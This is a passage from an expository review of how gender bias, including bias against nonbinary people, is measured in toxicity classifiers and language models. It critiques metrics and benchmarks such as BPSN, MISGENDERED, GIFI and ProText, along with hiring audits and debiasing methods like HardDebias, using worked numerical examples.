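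A third group with 1 percent of the texts would barely affect the women's score, and its own score would compare it with women and men merged into one background. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting each pairwise comparison separately, which takes six BPSN scores for three groups.

### From neutral words to nonbinary people

The 15 neutral terms do not refer specifically to nonbinary people, although Sobhani and colleagues say their test recognizes the non-binary nature of gender. Like a sentence with a neutral first name, "You are a stupid adult" could be about anyone. The scores for neutral and male sentences may be similar only because neither kind contains the female words that raise the score.

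Several of the neutral terms cause further problems:

- "They" and "them" can be plural, so a classifier has no way to tell that "I hate them" is supposed to be about one person.
- "Nibling" (a niece or nephew) and "pibling" (an aunt or uncle) are so rare that the classifier probably learned nothing about them.
- Some of the rewriter's neutral nouns, such as "actor" and "waiter", are also the traditional male forms.

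The researchers suspected that the neutral words lean male in word2vec, so they measured where each one lies on a line between "he" and "she". Ten of the 13 entries they list lean toward "he", most strongly "child" (−0.20), "parent" and "spouse" (both −0.18). "Person" is near the middle at −0.02, while "they" (0.06) and "kid" (0.12) lean toward "she". The overall lean toward "he" may help to explain the results, but the paper gives no values for words such as "father" or "mother", so it is hard to judge whether −0.20 is a strong lean.

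The labels are also uncertain, because nobody checked whether abusive tweets were still abusive after the rewriting. "She belongs in the kitchen" is sexist, but "They belong in the kitchen" might refer to pans, and it would keep the abusive label. The templates can also produce sentences with doubtful labels, such as "Being a parent is awful", which counts as abusive in this test.

The classifiers also did poorly on the template sentences, recognizing only 37 percent of the abusive ones after training on Hate Speech, 47 percent after Abusive Tweets and 48 percent after Hate Speech and Offensive. The Abusive Tweets classifier had AUC values of 0.96 to 0.99, so apparently it scored nearly all abusive sentences higher than harmless ones, but more than half of the abusive sentences still fell below its cutoff. High AUC values therefore do not mean that a classifier catches abuse in practice.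 The paper does not break these percentages down by gender, so it gives no true positive rate for any of the three groups.

In 2019, Borkan and colleagues ran a template test that included the word "nonbinary" itself among 50 identity words, in about 77,000 sentences. They tested two versions of Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. For "nonbinary", the newer version had a BPSN of 1.0 and a BNSP of 0.99, the same as for "male" and "female". For "gay", its BPSN was 0.84. The result offers limited reassurance for nonbinary people, because the sentences were deliberately simple and the same researchers found more bias when they used real comments.

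### Tests on natural text

A year after the three-group study, two of its researchers, Sobhani and Delany (2024), replaced the templates with real posts in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*. They wrote a program that labels each text female or male by looking for phrases such as "that guy" or "her choice". They then trained BERT, a stronger language model than the BiLSTM, on three hate-speech datasets. Two contain the same tweets as before, and the third, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, has over 44,000 posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites.

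The table shows the true positive rate for texts about women minus the rate for texts about men, followed by the average accuracy over the two classes:

| Dataset | Gap, offensive texts | Gap, harmless texts | Accuracy, real texts | Accuracy, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Speech | 9.3 points | −8.6 points | 82.7% | 68.6% |
| Hate Speech and Offensive | 2.0 points | −8.3 points | 93.0% | 73.0% |
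| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 3.3 points | −10.9 points | 80.8% | 78.5% |

On all three datasets, BERT recognized more of the offensive texts about women than about men, and also wrongly flagged more of the harmless texts about women. This pattern matches the 2023 results on the first two datasets and makes it less likely that the templates alone produced those earlier results. The lower accuracy on templates suggests that they do not closely resemble real posts.

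Sobhani and Delany use binary gender labels, which they name as a limitation, and they plan to include nonbinary people in later work. One of the datasets they used to check their labeling program has a nonbinary category, but they left it out.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, selected tweets by people with nonbinary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. Each tweet contained a slur in a possibly harmless sense, such as the writer's name for themselves. The toxicity classifier Detoxify had rated these tweets highly toxic. The researchers turned them into 109 templates and inserted eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Six transgender or nonbinary annotators judged whether each text was harmful. They considered 15.5 percent of the texts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4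 percent if the author did not.

The researchers tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models from that time (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). No model had an F1 score above 0.24 on 464 texts whose wording clearly shows that the author belongs to the group. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, another name for the true positive rate. The published recall values are all multiples of one fifteenth, so probably only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful. With so few, even a modest number of false alarms makes F1 low. With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.05, so it would have flagged about 280 texts to catch 14 harmful ones, and more than half of the harmless texts would have been false alarms.

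This is much better evidence about nonbinary people than sentences about siblings and adults, because the wording comes from nonbinary people's own tweets and people from the community labeled them. It does not measure a gap between gender groups, because it includes no comparable tweets by women and men who are not transgender. The false alarm rate for ordinary tweets by nonbinary people is also probably lower than the measured rate, because Dorn and colleagues picked tweets that one classifier had already rated as toxic.

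### Newer moderation models

Newer systems still react to identity words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found that the services often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate.

The most recent test of this kind points to a different problem for women. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on 421 templates from HateCheck, a standard set of test sentences. Each template had seven versions, about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All four models had an average accuracy of more than 95 percent over the two classes. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more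 often.

The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 described sentences expressing contempt for trans people as hate speech against a group, but often described the same sentences about women as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably help.

The older classifiers raised too many false alarms about women, while these models miss too much hate against them. But the two findings rest on different comparison groups. Sobhani and colleagues compared women with men and neutral wording, while Wang and Song compared women with six groups that are frequent targets of hate. A model could easily score sentences about women higher than sentences about men but lower than sentences about Muslims. HateCheck has no versions about men or nonbinary people, so these results cannot show whether the bias has reversed.

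Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, use a list of 34 target groups that includes "Non-Binary or Third Gender" among its six gender groups. They tested Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, on an existing set of 7,838 machine-written texts about the same 34 groups. Its F1 score was 84.2 percent for the gender category but only 73.8 percent for texts about men. Combining the six groups into a single gender score can therefore hide differences between them, as merging any groups can. On the full set of texts, two newer general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6 (89.0 percent) and DeepSeek V4-Flash (88.4 percent), scored higher than Llama Guard 3 (85.5 percent).

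Zhang and colleagues also had eight language models write new texts in the voices of invented characters. Of these texts, 25,318 are about nonbinary people, and 1,338 of those are labeled hateful, which would be enough to estimate a true positive rate near 80 percent to within about 2 points. But the labels come from a vote among six AI systems, including Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool, so testing either system on these texts would partly compare it with its own answers.

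## Language-model tests with more than two genders

Researchers separately test how language models make decisions about people and how they write about them. An outcome test checks whether a model gives people different results, such as a job offer or a salary, because of their gender. A pronoun test checks whether a model refers to people by the right pronouns. A model could pass either test and fail the other. For example, it could use "xe" correctly but still reject job applicants who go by "xe" more often than other applicants.

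### Hiring with three sets of pronouns

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to act as hiring managers. They combined each of 120 real résumés from 24 industries with each of 25 fairly gender-neutral names, such as Riley and Casey. Each combination appeared three times, once with each of "(she/her)", "(he/him)" and "(they/them)" after the name, which made 3,000 applications for each set of pronouns. For each application, the models answered separate questions about how qualified the candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. A second experiment used clearly female and male names without pronouns.

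On average, the models were 14.5 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But five of the seven models offered women less pay. Across all industries, the pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The largest gap in any one industry was 11 cents, in Mistral's offers to consultants.

The results for they/them candidates, whom the paper calls non-binary, were less consistent. The models generally rated them the most qualified, but hiring showed no clear pattern. Mistral and the smallest Llama 2 model offered them less pay than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13B version of Llama 2 offered them more. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may not have correctly interpreted "they/them" on a résumé.

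The paper also gives p-values for these differences. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the pronouns had no effect. This table counts the models, out of seven, with a p-value below 0.05 when the researchers used their basic prompt:

| Question | Women and men | They/them and men | They/them and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| How qualified? | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| How much pay? | 5 | 3 | 4 |

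A test with only "she" and "he" would have found a significant difference in ratings for two models, whereas comparing "they" with "he" shows a significant difference for six. No model rated they/them candidates significantly differently from women, so the evidence that they/them candidates were rated highest is strong only in comparison with men. For hiring, the paper gives a single p-value for all three groups together, which doesn't identify the group that differs from the others.

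All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024. Their results are weak evidence about the models that employers might use now.

### A bias score made of p-values

Gerszberg and colleagues combine the comparisons into one bias score, which is meant to be the average of 1 − p over all pairs of genders:

bias = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of genders, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The printed formula counts each pair twice, which would double the score. Counting each pair once gives an average between 0 and 1.

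This average can fall when researchers add a third group, even if the model treats that group badly. When a prompt told Mistral to evaluate candidates fairly, the p-values for its pay offers were 0.0002 for women and men, 0.0002 for they/them candidates and men, and 0.89 for women and they/them candidates. With only women and men, the score is 1.00. With all three groups, it is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.70. Mistral offered both women and they/them candidates less than men, but the three-group score makes it look less biased because its offers to women and they/them candidates were similar. By contrast, adding a group can never reduce the largest pairwise gap.

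A p-value also depends on the number of applications. If a model hires 52 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men, 1 − p is about 0.38 with 300 applications per group, 0.88 with 3,000, and 0.998 with 12,000. The three groups in this study are equally large, so differences in group size don't distort the comparisons within it. In a dataset with few nonbinary people, the pairs that include them would tend to have high p-values and lower the score.

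If the samples are independent, an unbiased model would score about 0.5 on average, not zero as the researchers assume, because p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when gender has no effect. Reporting the hiring rates and pay offers with intervals would avoid all of these problems.

### A larger audit with two genders

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is a newer study with much more data but only two genders. It used about 6,000 real US job postings and 48,048 pairs of fictitious applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a man's name and the other a woman's. Thirteen models decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

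A pair shows a preference only when the two applicants get different answers. With Claude 3 Haiku, only the woman got a yes in 3,926 pairs, and only the man did in 1,137. The difference is 2,789 pairs, or 5.8 percent of the total, so women got a yes 5.8 percentage points more often than men.

Ten of the models significantly favored women, by between 0.2 and 5.8 points. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the only one that significantly favored men, by 1.9 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. For GPT-5.4-mini, which came out in March 2026, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14 points in favor of women to 0.35 points in favor of men. The whole interval is close to zero, which is good evidence of nearly equal treatment in this task.

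Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias reversed between model generations. But their audit includes only one model from 2023, and Gerszberg and colleagues found that models of about the same age favored women in hiring on average. The prompt, the résumés and the way an application signals gender may matter as much as a model's age. In two of the models Gerszberg and colleagues tested, the pay gap between women and men was about twice as large when pronouns signaled gender as when names did. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the effects of an audit's design can be about as large as the demographic bias it is supposed to measure.

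The audit by Gao and colleagues can show whether a fairly recent model prefers men's or women's names, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, but not how the model treats an applicant who states "they/them". Gerszberg and colleagues can compare all three sets of pronouns, but only for obsolete models. Adding a they/them applicant to each pair in the newer audit would show how newer models treat these applicants and would require only 50 percent more queries.

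### Bias that direct questions miss

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues looked for bias that models do not show when asked about it directly. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish.

In the first test, a model assigned positive and negative words to either "transgender" or "cisgender", which means not transgender. The bias score is:

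bias = Nₜ/(Pₜ + Nₜ) + P꜀/(P꜀ + N꜀) − 1

N and P are the numbers of negative and positive words, and t and c stand for "transgender" and "cisgender". If a model assigns four negative words and one positive word to "transgender", and one negative and four positive words to "cisgender", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means "transgender" gets the more positive words. Most scores were positive in both languages, with consistent bias in words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. The same models showed no bias when the researchers asked them outright.

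In the second test, the models had to give a medical appointment to one of two fictitious patients, one cisgender and one transgender. The researchers used 100 pairs and presented each pair in both orders. The OpenAI and Gemini models chose transgender patients more often for HIV tests, other tests for sexually transmitted infections, and mental health care. Most models favored cisgender patients for gynecology, breast care, and prostate examinations. These preferences weakened but did not disappear when the patients had equally urgent symptoms.

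Some of the models' explanations contain medical errors. Llama 3, for instance, did not choose a transgender patient for an ultrasound, on the mistaken grounds that gender-affirming care had removed the need for one. The gynecology results are most worrying when both patients in a pair may need the service, such as a cisgender woman and a transgender man.

A forced choice probably exaggerates the bias, since even a slight preference can decide every pair. A clinic that assessed patients one at a time might see a much smaller effect. The test also compares only two groups, though on a different attribute, so its results do not show whether models treat transgender women, transgender men and nonbinary people alike.

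### Filling in a stated pronoun

The best-known pronoun test is *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023). Each item gives a person's pronouns, followed by a sentence with one pronoun missing, as in "Sam's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr. Sam has lost ___ keys." The test covers "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns, each in five grammatical forms. With ten sentences per form, 500 first names and 14 ways of stating the pronouns, it has about 3.8 million items.

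The models of the time chose the right pronoun for 75.9 percent of the items with "he" or "she", 34.2 percent of those with "they" and 7.7 percent of those with neopronouns. Since they chose from a list of 11 pronouns, random guessing would have been right about 9 percent of the time. The models also relied heavily on names. Accuracy for "he" was 92.1 percent with male names and 34.7 percent with female names, so they would also have misgendered many men with female names.

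Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the test in the summer of 2025 with five newer models. These are the percentages of correct answers without any worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | he | she | they | Neopronouns (average of eight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested in 2023, average | 75.4 | 76.3 | 34.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
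| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet did well on the task, and both did at least as well with neopronouns as with "he". DeepSeek-V3's results are odd, because a model that can write fluent English should be able to use "he". Tang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained less English. It seems more likely that the model misinterpreted the task, since a few worked examples raised its accuracy to 77.9 percent for "he" and 89.1 percent for neopronouns.

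Correct pronoun use does not guarantee equal treatment. GPT-4o used nearly every pronoun correctly in these tests, but it was one of the models that allocated medical appointments differently to transgender and cisgender patients.

Tang and colleagues added a reverse task with 19,800 items. The model is given a short text with a name and a pronoun and labels the person as male, female or nonbinary. GPT-4o was right 99 percent of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet was right for only 41.7 percent of the people with a female name and the pronoun "he", although it did well on nearly all other combinations of name and pronoun.

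A high score on this task may not be desirable. The answer key treats everyone who goes by a neopronoun as nonbinary, but Hossain and colleagues point out that pronouns do not determine a person's gender. A careful reader would want a "cannot tell" option, which the test does not offer.

### Harder pronoun tests

The sentences in *MISGENDERED* are short and are about one person, whose pronouns the model has just read. Real texts often mention several people. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 test with more than five million items, some of which mention a second person with different pronouns. One extra sentence about that person lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percent, while human readers made almost no errors. Accuracy was highest for "he", followed by "she", "they" and "xe". *GRUFF* (2026) extends this kind of test to German, where job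 titles often indicate the person's gender too.

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how models rewrite whole texts. They had 100 people write 640 short messages and notes, averaging 66 words each. The main person in each text has a name, job, title or family role, and the text refers to that person as "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote every text twice, once in the style of a news report and once to make it funnier.

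The researchers distinguish two errors. Misgendering means changing a gendered word so that it indicates a different gender. Gendering means adding "he" or "she" when the original text uses neither for that person. When the original had "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5 percent of the time. When it had "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she". Their choices followed stereotypes, with "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors, and they tended to use "he" when the job or name gave no hint.

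In one case, a message used "they" for a Mrs. Thompson throughout. GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its own sentences but left "they" unchanged inside a quotation. In another, Gemini treated "they" as plural and changed a neighbor's name from "Mr. Jackson" to "the Jacksons".

GPT-4o therefore seems reliable with "they" in one test and unreliable in the other, probably because *MISGENDERED* states the person's pronouns explicitly, whereas *ProText* only uses them.

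The scoring is more lenient when a model replaces "he" with "they", which carries no penalty. Gemini did this for a male florist and a male hairdresser. Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that some people would experience this as misgendering. The researchers left out neopronouns because none of the people who wrote the texts used them.

The *ProText* experiment took place in April 2025, and Tang and colleagues used the July 2025 versions of their models. Models released in late 2026 may do considerably better, especially on the longer texts, but neither study can show whether they do.

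### Seven tests in one index

The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) combines pronoun tests with several others. It covers the same 11 sets of pronouns as *MISGENDERED* and has seven components, each with a score that is supposed to run from 0 to 1:

| Component | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun recognition | Whether the model continues a text with the pronouns already in it | 1/(1 + CV) |
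| Sentiment | How much the tone of a continuation changes with the pronoun | 1 − average deviation |
| Toxicity | How much its toxicity changes with the pronoun | 1 − average deviation |
| Counterfactual fairness | Whether continuations for different pronouns resemble each other | share of similar pairs |
| Stereotypes | Which pronouns the model chooses for a friend with a certain trait or hobby | 1 − Σ(O − 1/G)² |
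| Occupations | Which pronouns it chooses for a friend with a certain job | 1 − Σ(O − 1/G)² |
| Math | Whether its accuracy on word problems changes with the pronoun | 1/(1 + CV) |

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the accuracies for the different pronouns divided by their mean. O is the share of the model's answers that use a given set of pronouns, and G is the number of sets. For stereotypes and occupations, the sum is averaged over all prompts. The index is the plain average of the seven scores, multiplied by 100:

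GIFI = 100 × (sum of the seven scores) / 7

Shan and colleagues tested 22 models. Three of them had the same average of 0.67, or 67 on the index:

| Component | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun recognition | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Stereotypes | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
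| Occupations | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Math | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Someone who goes by "xe" would have good reason to prefer Claude 4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the two score equally on the index. Gemini makes up for its low score in pronoun recognition mainly with its score for occupations. Its pronoun score is low partly because nearly half of its continuations contained no pronouns. The test counts these as failures, even though a text without pronouns doesn't misgender anyone.

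Even the separate scores can mislead, because a model that is less accurate for every set of pronouns can get a higher score. If one model uses every set of pronouns correctly 20 percent of the time, the standard deviation is zero and its score for pronoun recognition is a perfect 1. Another model might be right 95 percent of the time for "he", "she" and "they", and 70 percent of the time for each of the eight neopronouns. Its mean is 76.8 percent and its standard deviation is 11.1 points, so its coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.145 and its score is 1/(1 + 0.145) = 0.87.

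The accuracies are more informative than the scores. Claude 4 used the right pronouns 75 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o 73 percent. Both had averaged over 95 percent in the test by Tang and colleagues, which states the pronouns first. For the rarest neopronouns, even the best models were rarely right more than half the time. Claude 4 sometimes treated an unexpected pronoun as a mistake. For example, when a text used "his" for a person named Sophia, Claude 4 continued it with "she".

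The formula for stereotypes and occupations sets a strange ideal. It gives a perfect score to a model that uses every set of pronouns equally often for an unspecified friend. The researchers left "they" out of this part because models use it so often. Eight of the ten remaining sets are neopronouns, so a perfect model would use neopronouns 80 percent of the time. In practice no model used any of them without prompting. A model that chose "he" and "she" equally often would score

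1 − [2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² + 8 × (0 − 0.1)²] = 0.60

and one that always chose "he" would score 0.10. Some published scores fall outside this range. Llama 4 has 0.08 for occupations and Phi-3 has 0.72 for stereotypes, so the actual calculation must have differed from the printed formula.

A plain average also gives more influence to components whose scores vary more. Sentiment scores range from 0.65 to 0.83 and can change the index by less than 3 points, while counterfactual fairness scores range from 0.25 to 0.99 and can change it by more than 10. Counterfactual fairness scores are probably also sensitive to chance, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A low score may therefore reflect this variation as well as the effect of the pronoun. Running each prompt twice with the same pronoun would show how much the answers differ by chance.

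## Whether bias reduction tested on women and men helps other groups

Bias reduction covers any change to data, training or outputs aimed at shrinking gaps between groups. Many methods change the training so that it minimizes a sum like this one:

share of errors + β × |women's rate − men's rate|

The number β determines how much the gap counts. Nonbinary people affect only the first part, and only if the training data include them. Suppose 1 percent of the surgeons in the data are nonbinary, the rest are half women and half men, and training has to choose between two classifiers:

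| | Women found | Men found | Nonbinary people found | Errors | Gap | Sum with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 82% | 86% | 70% | 16.1 | 4 | 20.1 |
| Classifier B | 84% | 84% | 50% | 16.3 | 0 | 16.3 |

Training selects B, which closes the gap between women and men but misses half of the nonbinary surgeons instead of 30 percent. It would also select B if B missed only 10 percent of them. The gap between women and men therefore doesn't show whether the third group gains or loses.

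### Removing a direction and swapping words

Some methods have no explicit gap term but still depend on a pair of genders. One of the best known, HardDebias from 2016, changes word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a classifier. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and scale the result to length one: g = (she − he) / |she − he|.
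2. For a word that should be neutral, such as "surgeon", calculate how far its vector w points in that direction: w · g.
3. Subtract that part: w′ = w − (w · g) g.

Now w′ · g is zero, so "surgeon" is no more closely associated with "he" than with "she". Take vectors with only two numbers: "she" is (1, 0), "he" is (−1, 0), "xe" is (0, 1) and "surgeon" is (−0.4, −0.5). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the products gives the association between two words:

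| Association with "surgeon" | she | he | xe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| After | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The method removes the difference between "she" and "he" but does not help "xe". Its association with "surgeon" used to be almost level with that of "she" and is now well below it. If "xe" were (−0.5, 1) instead, its association with "surgeon" would fall from −0.3 to −0.5, because the method would remove the part of "surgeon" that it had in common with "xe".

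Word swapping instead adds altered copies of sentences to the training texts. For "She is a surgeon", the researcher adds "He is a surgeon" with the same label, so that the classifier learns to ignore the difference. A list that pairs female and male words has no partner for "xe", so "Xe is a surgeon" gets no copy. If the data contain 100 sentences with "she", 100 with "he" and 2 with "xe", swapping produces 200, 200 and 2. The share of "xe" falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the classifier gets no paired examples from which to learn that "xe" and "she" should lead to the same answer.

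These methods are less reliable than they look, even for women and men. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) applied three of them, including one that swaps words and one that removes a gender direction, to language models. They then trained the models to classify occupations and toxic comments. None of the three methods, used alone, consistently changed the gaps in the finished classifiers. Two common bias tests for language models also gave conflicting results, with one showing a large improvement where the other showed more bias. A separate program could still detect gender in the altered vectors, so Tokpo and colleagues conclude that the methods partly hide bias instead of removing it.

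### The word-substitution study

*Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on two tasks. One was predicting occupations in Bias in Bios, with two genders. The other was detecting toxic comments in Civil Comments, with four genders (male, female, transgender and non-binary) and several sexual orientations. The "non-binary" group is presumably the dataset's "other gender" tag.

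The researchers' main idea was to borrow a technique that protects classifiers against small changes in wording. During training, the technique estimates the worst error that replacing words with near-synonyms could cause and reduces that error. The permitted replacements for "girl" include "women" but not "boy". In a second version, the researchers added gender pairs such as "he" and "she" to the permitted replacements.

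They also tested three established methods. Besides HardDebias, these were adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess the group and the classifier learns to prevent it, and instance weighting, which gives some training texts more influence than others. To measure unfairness, they added up the distances between each group's rate and the overall rate, so zero is best. The figures for comments cover true and false positive rates, and those for biographies only true positive rates. These are the results for a simple neural network:

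| Method | Comments, all groups | Biographies, women and men |
|---|---|---|
| No bias reduction | 0.508 | 0.131 |
| HardDebias | 0.525 | 0.106 |
| Adversarial training | 0.491 | 0.114 |
| Instance weighting | 0.505 | 0.118 |
| Synonym training | 0.184 | 0.127 |
| Synonym training with gender pairs | 0.237 | 0.104 |
| Synonym training and HardDebias | 0.459 | 0.101 |
| Synonym training and adversarial training | 0.473 | 0.112 |
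| Synonym training and instance weighting | 0.165 | 0.113 |

HardDebias lowered the figure for women and men by 19 percent but raised the total for all groups by 3 percent. Adding gender pairs to synonym training improved results on biographies and worsened them on comments. The same happened with BERT, a stronger model, where the pairs improved the figure for biographies from 0.134 to 0.097 and worsened the figure for comments from 0.286 to 0.347.

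Pruksachatkun and colleagues conclude that methods built for two genders do not reduce harm for everyone, especially not for nonbinary people and people who are not heterosexual. They point out that the gender pairs contain no words for these groups, that HardDebias removes only one gender direction, and that the comments used for adversarial training were mostly about women and men. Instance weighting covered more groups. Combined with synonym training, it was by far the best of the three methods on comments, though on its own it did slightly worse than adversarial training.

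This explanation is plausible, but the published results do not prove it. They are totals over all groups, so the increase from 0.184 to 0.237 could come from any group, including women or men. All of the increase is in false positive rates, whose total rose from 0.005 to 0.062, while the total for true positive rates fell from 0.179 to 0.175. A total of 0.005 over so many groups probably means the classifier hardly ever flagged a harmless comment about anyone. With the gender pairs, it also became better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones (its AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.947), so another possible explanation is that it started to flag more comments. Even with the pairs, the total was less than half of what it was without any bias reduction.

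### Social Norm Bias

Cheng, Mackey and colleagues looked for bias that remains after a method has closed the gap between women and men. They call it Social Norm Bias when a classifier favors people whose biographies fit the pattern of the gender that dominates an occupation. For example, it might recognize a female surgeon more easily if her biography reads like a man's.

To measure this, they trained a model to tell "she" biographies from "he" biographies after removing names, pronouns and titles. The model was right 68 percent of the time. Its score for a biography shows how closely the wording resembles other "she" biographies. For each occupation, they calculated the correlation between this score and the occupation classifier's confidence, using only women who actually have that occupation. They then correlated the 28 results with the share of women in each occupation. A value near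 1 means that classifiers favor masculine wording in occupations with mostly men and feminine wording in those with mostly women.

These are the results for classifiers that use word vectors:

| Method | Typical gap between "she" and "he" | Social Norm Bias | Same, without job-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting women and men equally | 6.1 points | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Separate cutoffs for women and men | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
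| Separate classifiers for women and men | 6.0 points | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Repeated retraining with adjusted error costs | 3.5 points | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training | 15 points | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Using separate cutoffs for women and men closed the gap between them completely and left the most Social Norm Bias. A new cutoff changes how many women the classifier accepts but not how it ranks them, so the women whose biographies sound most like men's are still the first to be classified as surgeons.

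For the last column, the researchers repeated the measurement without words like "computer", which is more common in men's biographies but is also a fair clue that somebody is a software engineer. They say the trends stayed the same. That is true for the older kinds of classifier, but BERT's values dropped from between 0.46 and 0.48 to between −0.05 and 0.08, which is no evidence of bias.

These results all concern differences among women. Cheng and colleagues needed other biographies to study nonbinary people. According to *Are You Man Enough?*, an early workshop version of the study, Bias in Bios excludes biographies with neither "she" nor "he". The researchers searched the web archive again, using the same sentence pattern, for "they", "xe", "hir" and similar pronouns. Because "they" usually refers to several people, the researchers read a sample of 2,000 biographies containing that pronoun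 to find the ones about an individual. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 usable biographies. It had 21, compared with 10,677 professors' biographies with "she" in the main analysis.

For these 21 nonbinary professors, the correlation between feminine wording and the classifier's confidence was between 0.29 and 0.36, depending on the method. With a sample this small, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the 95 percent interval around 0.36 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7. The classifiers may have favored nonbinary professors whose biographies used more feminine wording, or there may be no such effect.

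A method with separate classifiers for women and men has none for a nonbinary professor, so the researchers had to run both. Separate cutoffs for women and men pose the same problem, because someone would have to decide which one to use for a nonbinary applicant.

### Training on predicted gender

Most of these methods need a gender label for every training text. If the labels are missing, researchers can train a second model to predict them and use the predictions instead. Leteno and colleagues do this in three steps:

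1. They train a gender predictor on texts with known labels, which may come from a different dataset.
2. They freeze the predictor and run it on the biographies.
3. They train the occupation classifier to be accurate while making its internal vectors as independent as possible of the predictor's.

The transfer between datasets worked well for women and men. Without bias reduction, the fairness score was 85.1.

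| Training data for the gender predictor | Predictor's accuracy | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of Bias in Bios | 99.0% | 89.0 |
| 8,640 artificial sentences | 98.1% | 88.9 |
| 2,700 machine-written descriptions of people | 98.4% | 88.9 |
| The same descriptions without common gendered words | 75.3% | 86.8 |
| The same, with an adjustment for differences between the datasets | 98.0% | 88.7 |

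The predictor has only two labels, so it groups every nonbinary person with the women or the men. Suppose it labels 5,000 surgeons "female", of whom 4,950 are women and 50 are nonbinary, and 5,000 surgeons "male", of whom 4,950 are men and 50 are nonbinary. The occupation classifier correctly identifies 80 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men as surgeons. If it identifies none of the nonbinary surgeons, both labeled groups have a rate of 79.2 percent. If it identifies all of them, both have a rate of 80.2 percent. The gap between the labeled groups is zero in both cases, so a penalty on that gap would be the same for both classifiers.

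Leteno and colleagues use the predictor's internal vectors rather than its final answers. These vectors might happen to separate nonbinary people from everyone else, but nothing in the predictor's training rewards that. Their guarantee for transfer between datasets is stated for two genders and assumes that a given text is equally likely to belong to a woman in both datasets. This assumption generally fails if the first dataset contains only women and men and the second also contains nonbinary people.

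The most detailed test of prediction errors is *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025). It applied six bias-reduction methods to criminal justice and credit card data after changing between 0 and 100 percent of the race or gender labels. It also used real gender predictors on the tweets of 736 politicians, where the task was to predict each politician's party. The fairness score is the lower of the two groups' rates of positive predictions divided by the higher, and a common rule of thumb requires at least 0.8.

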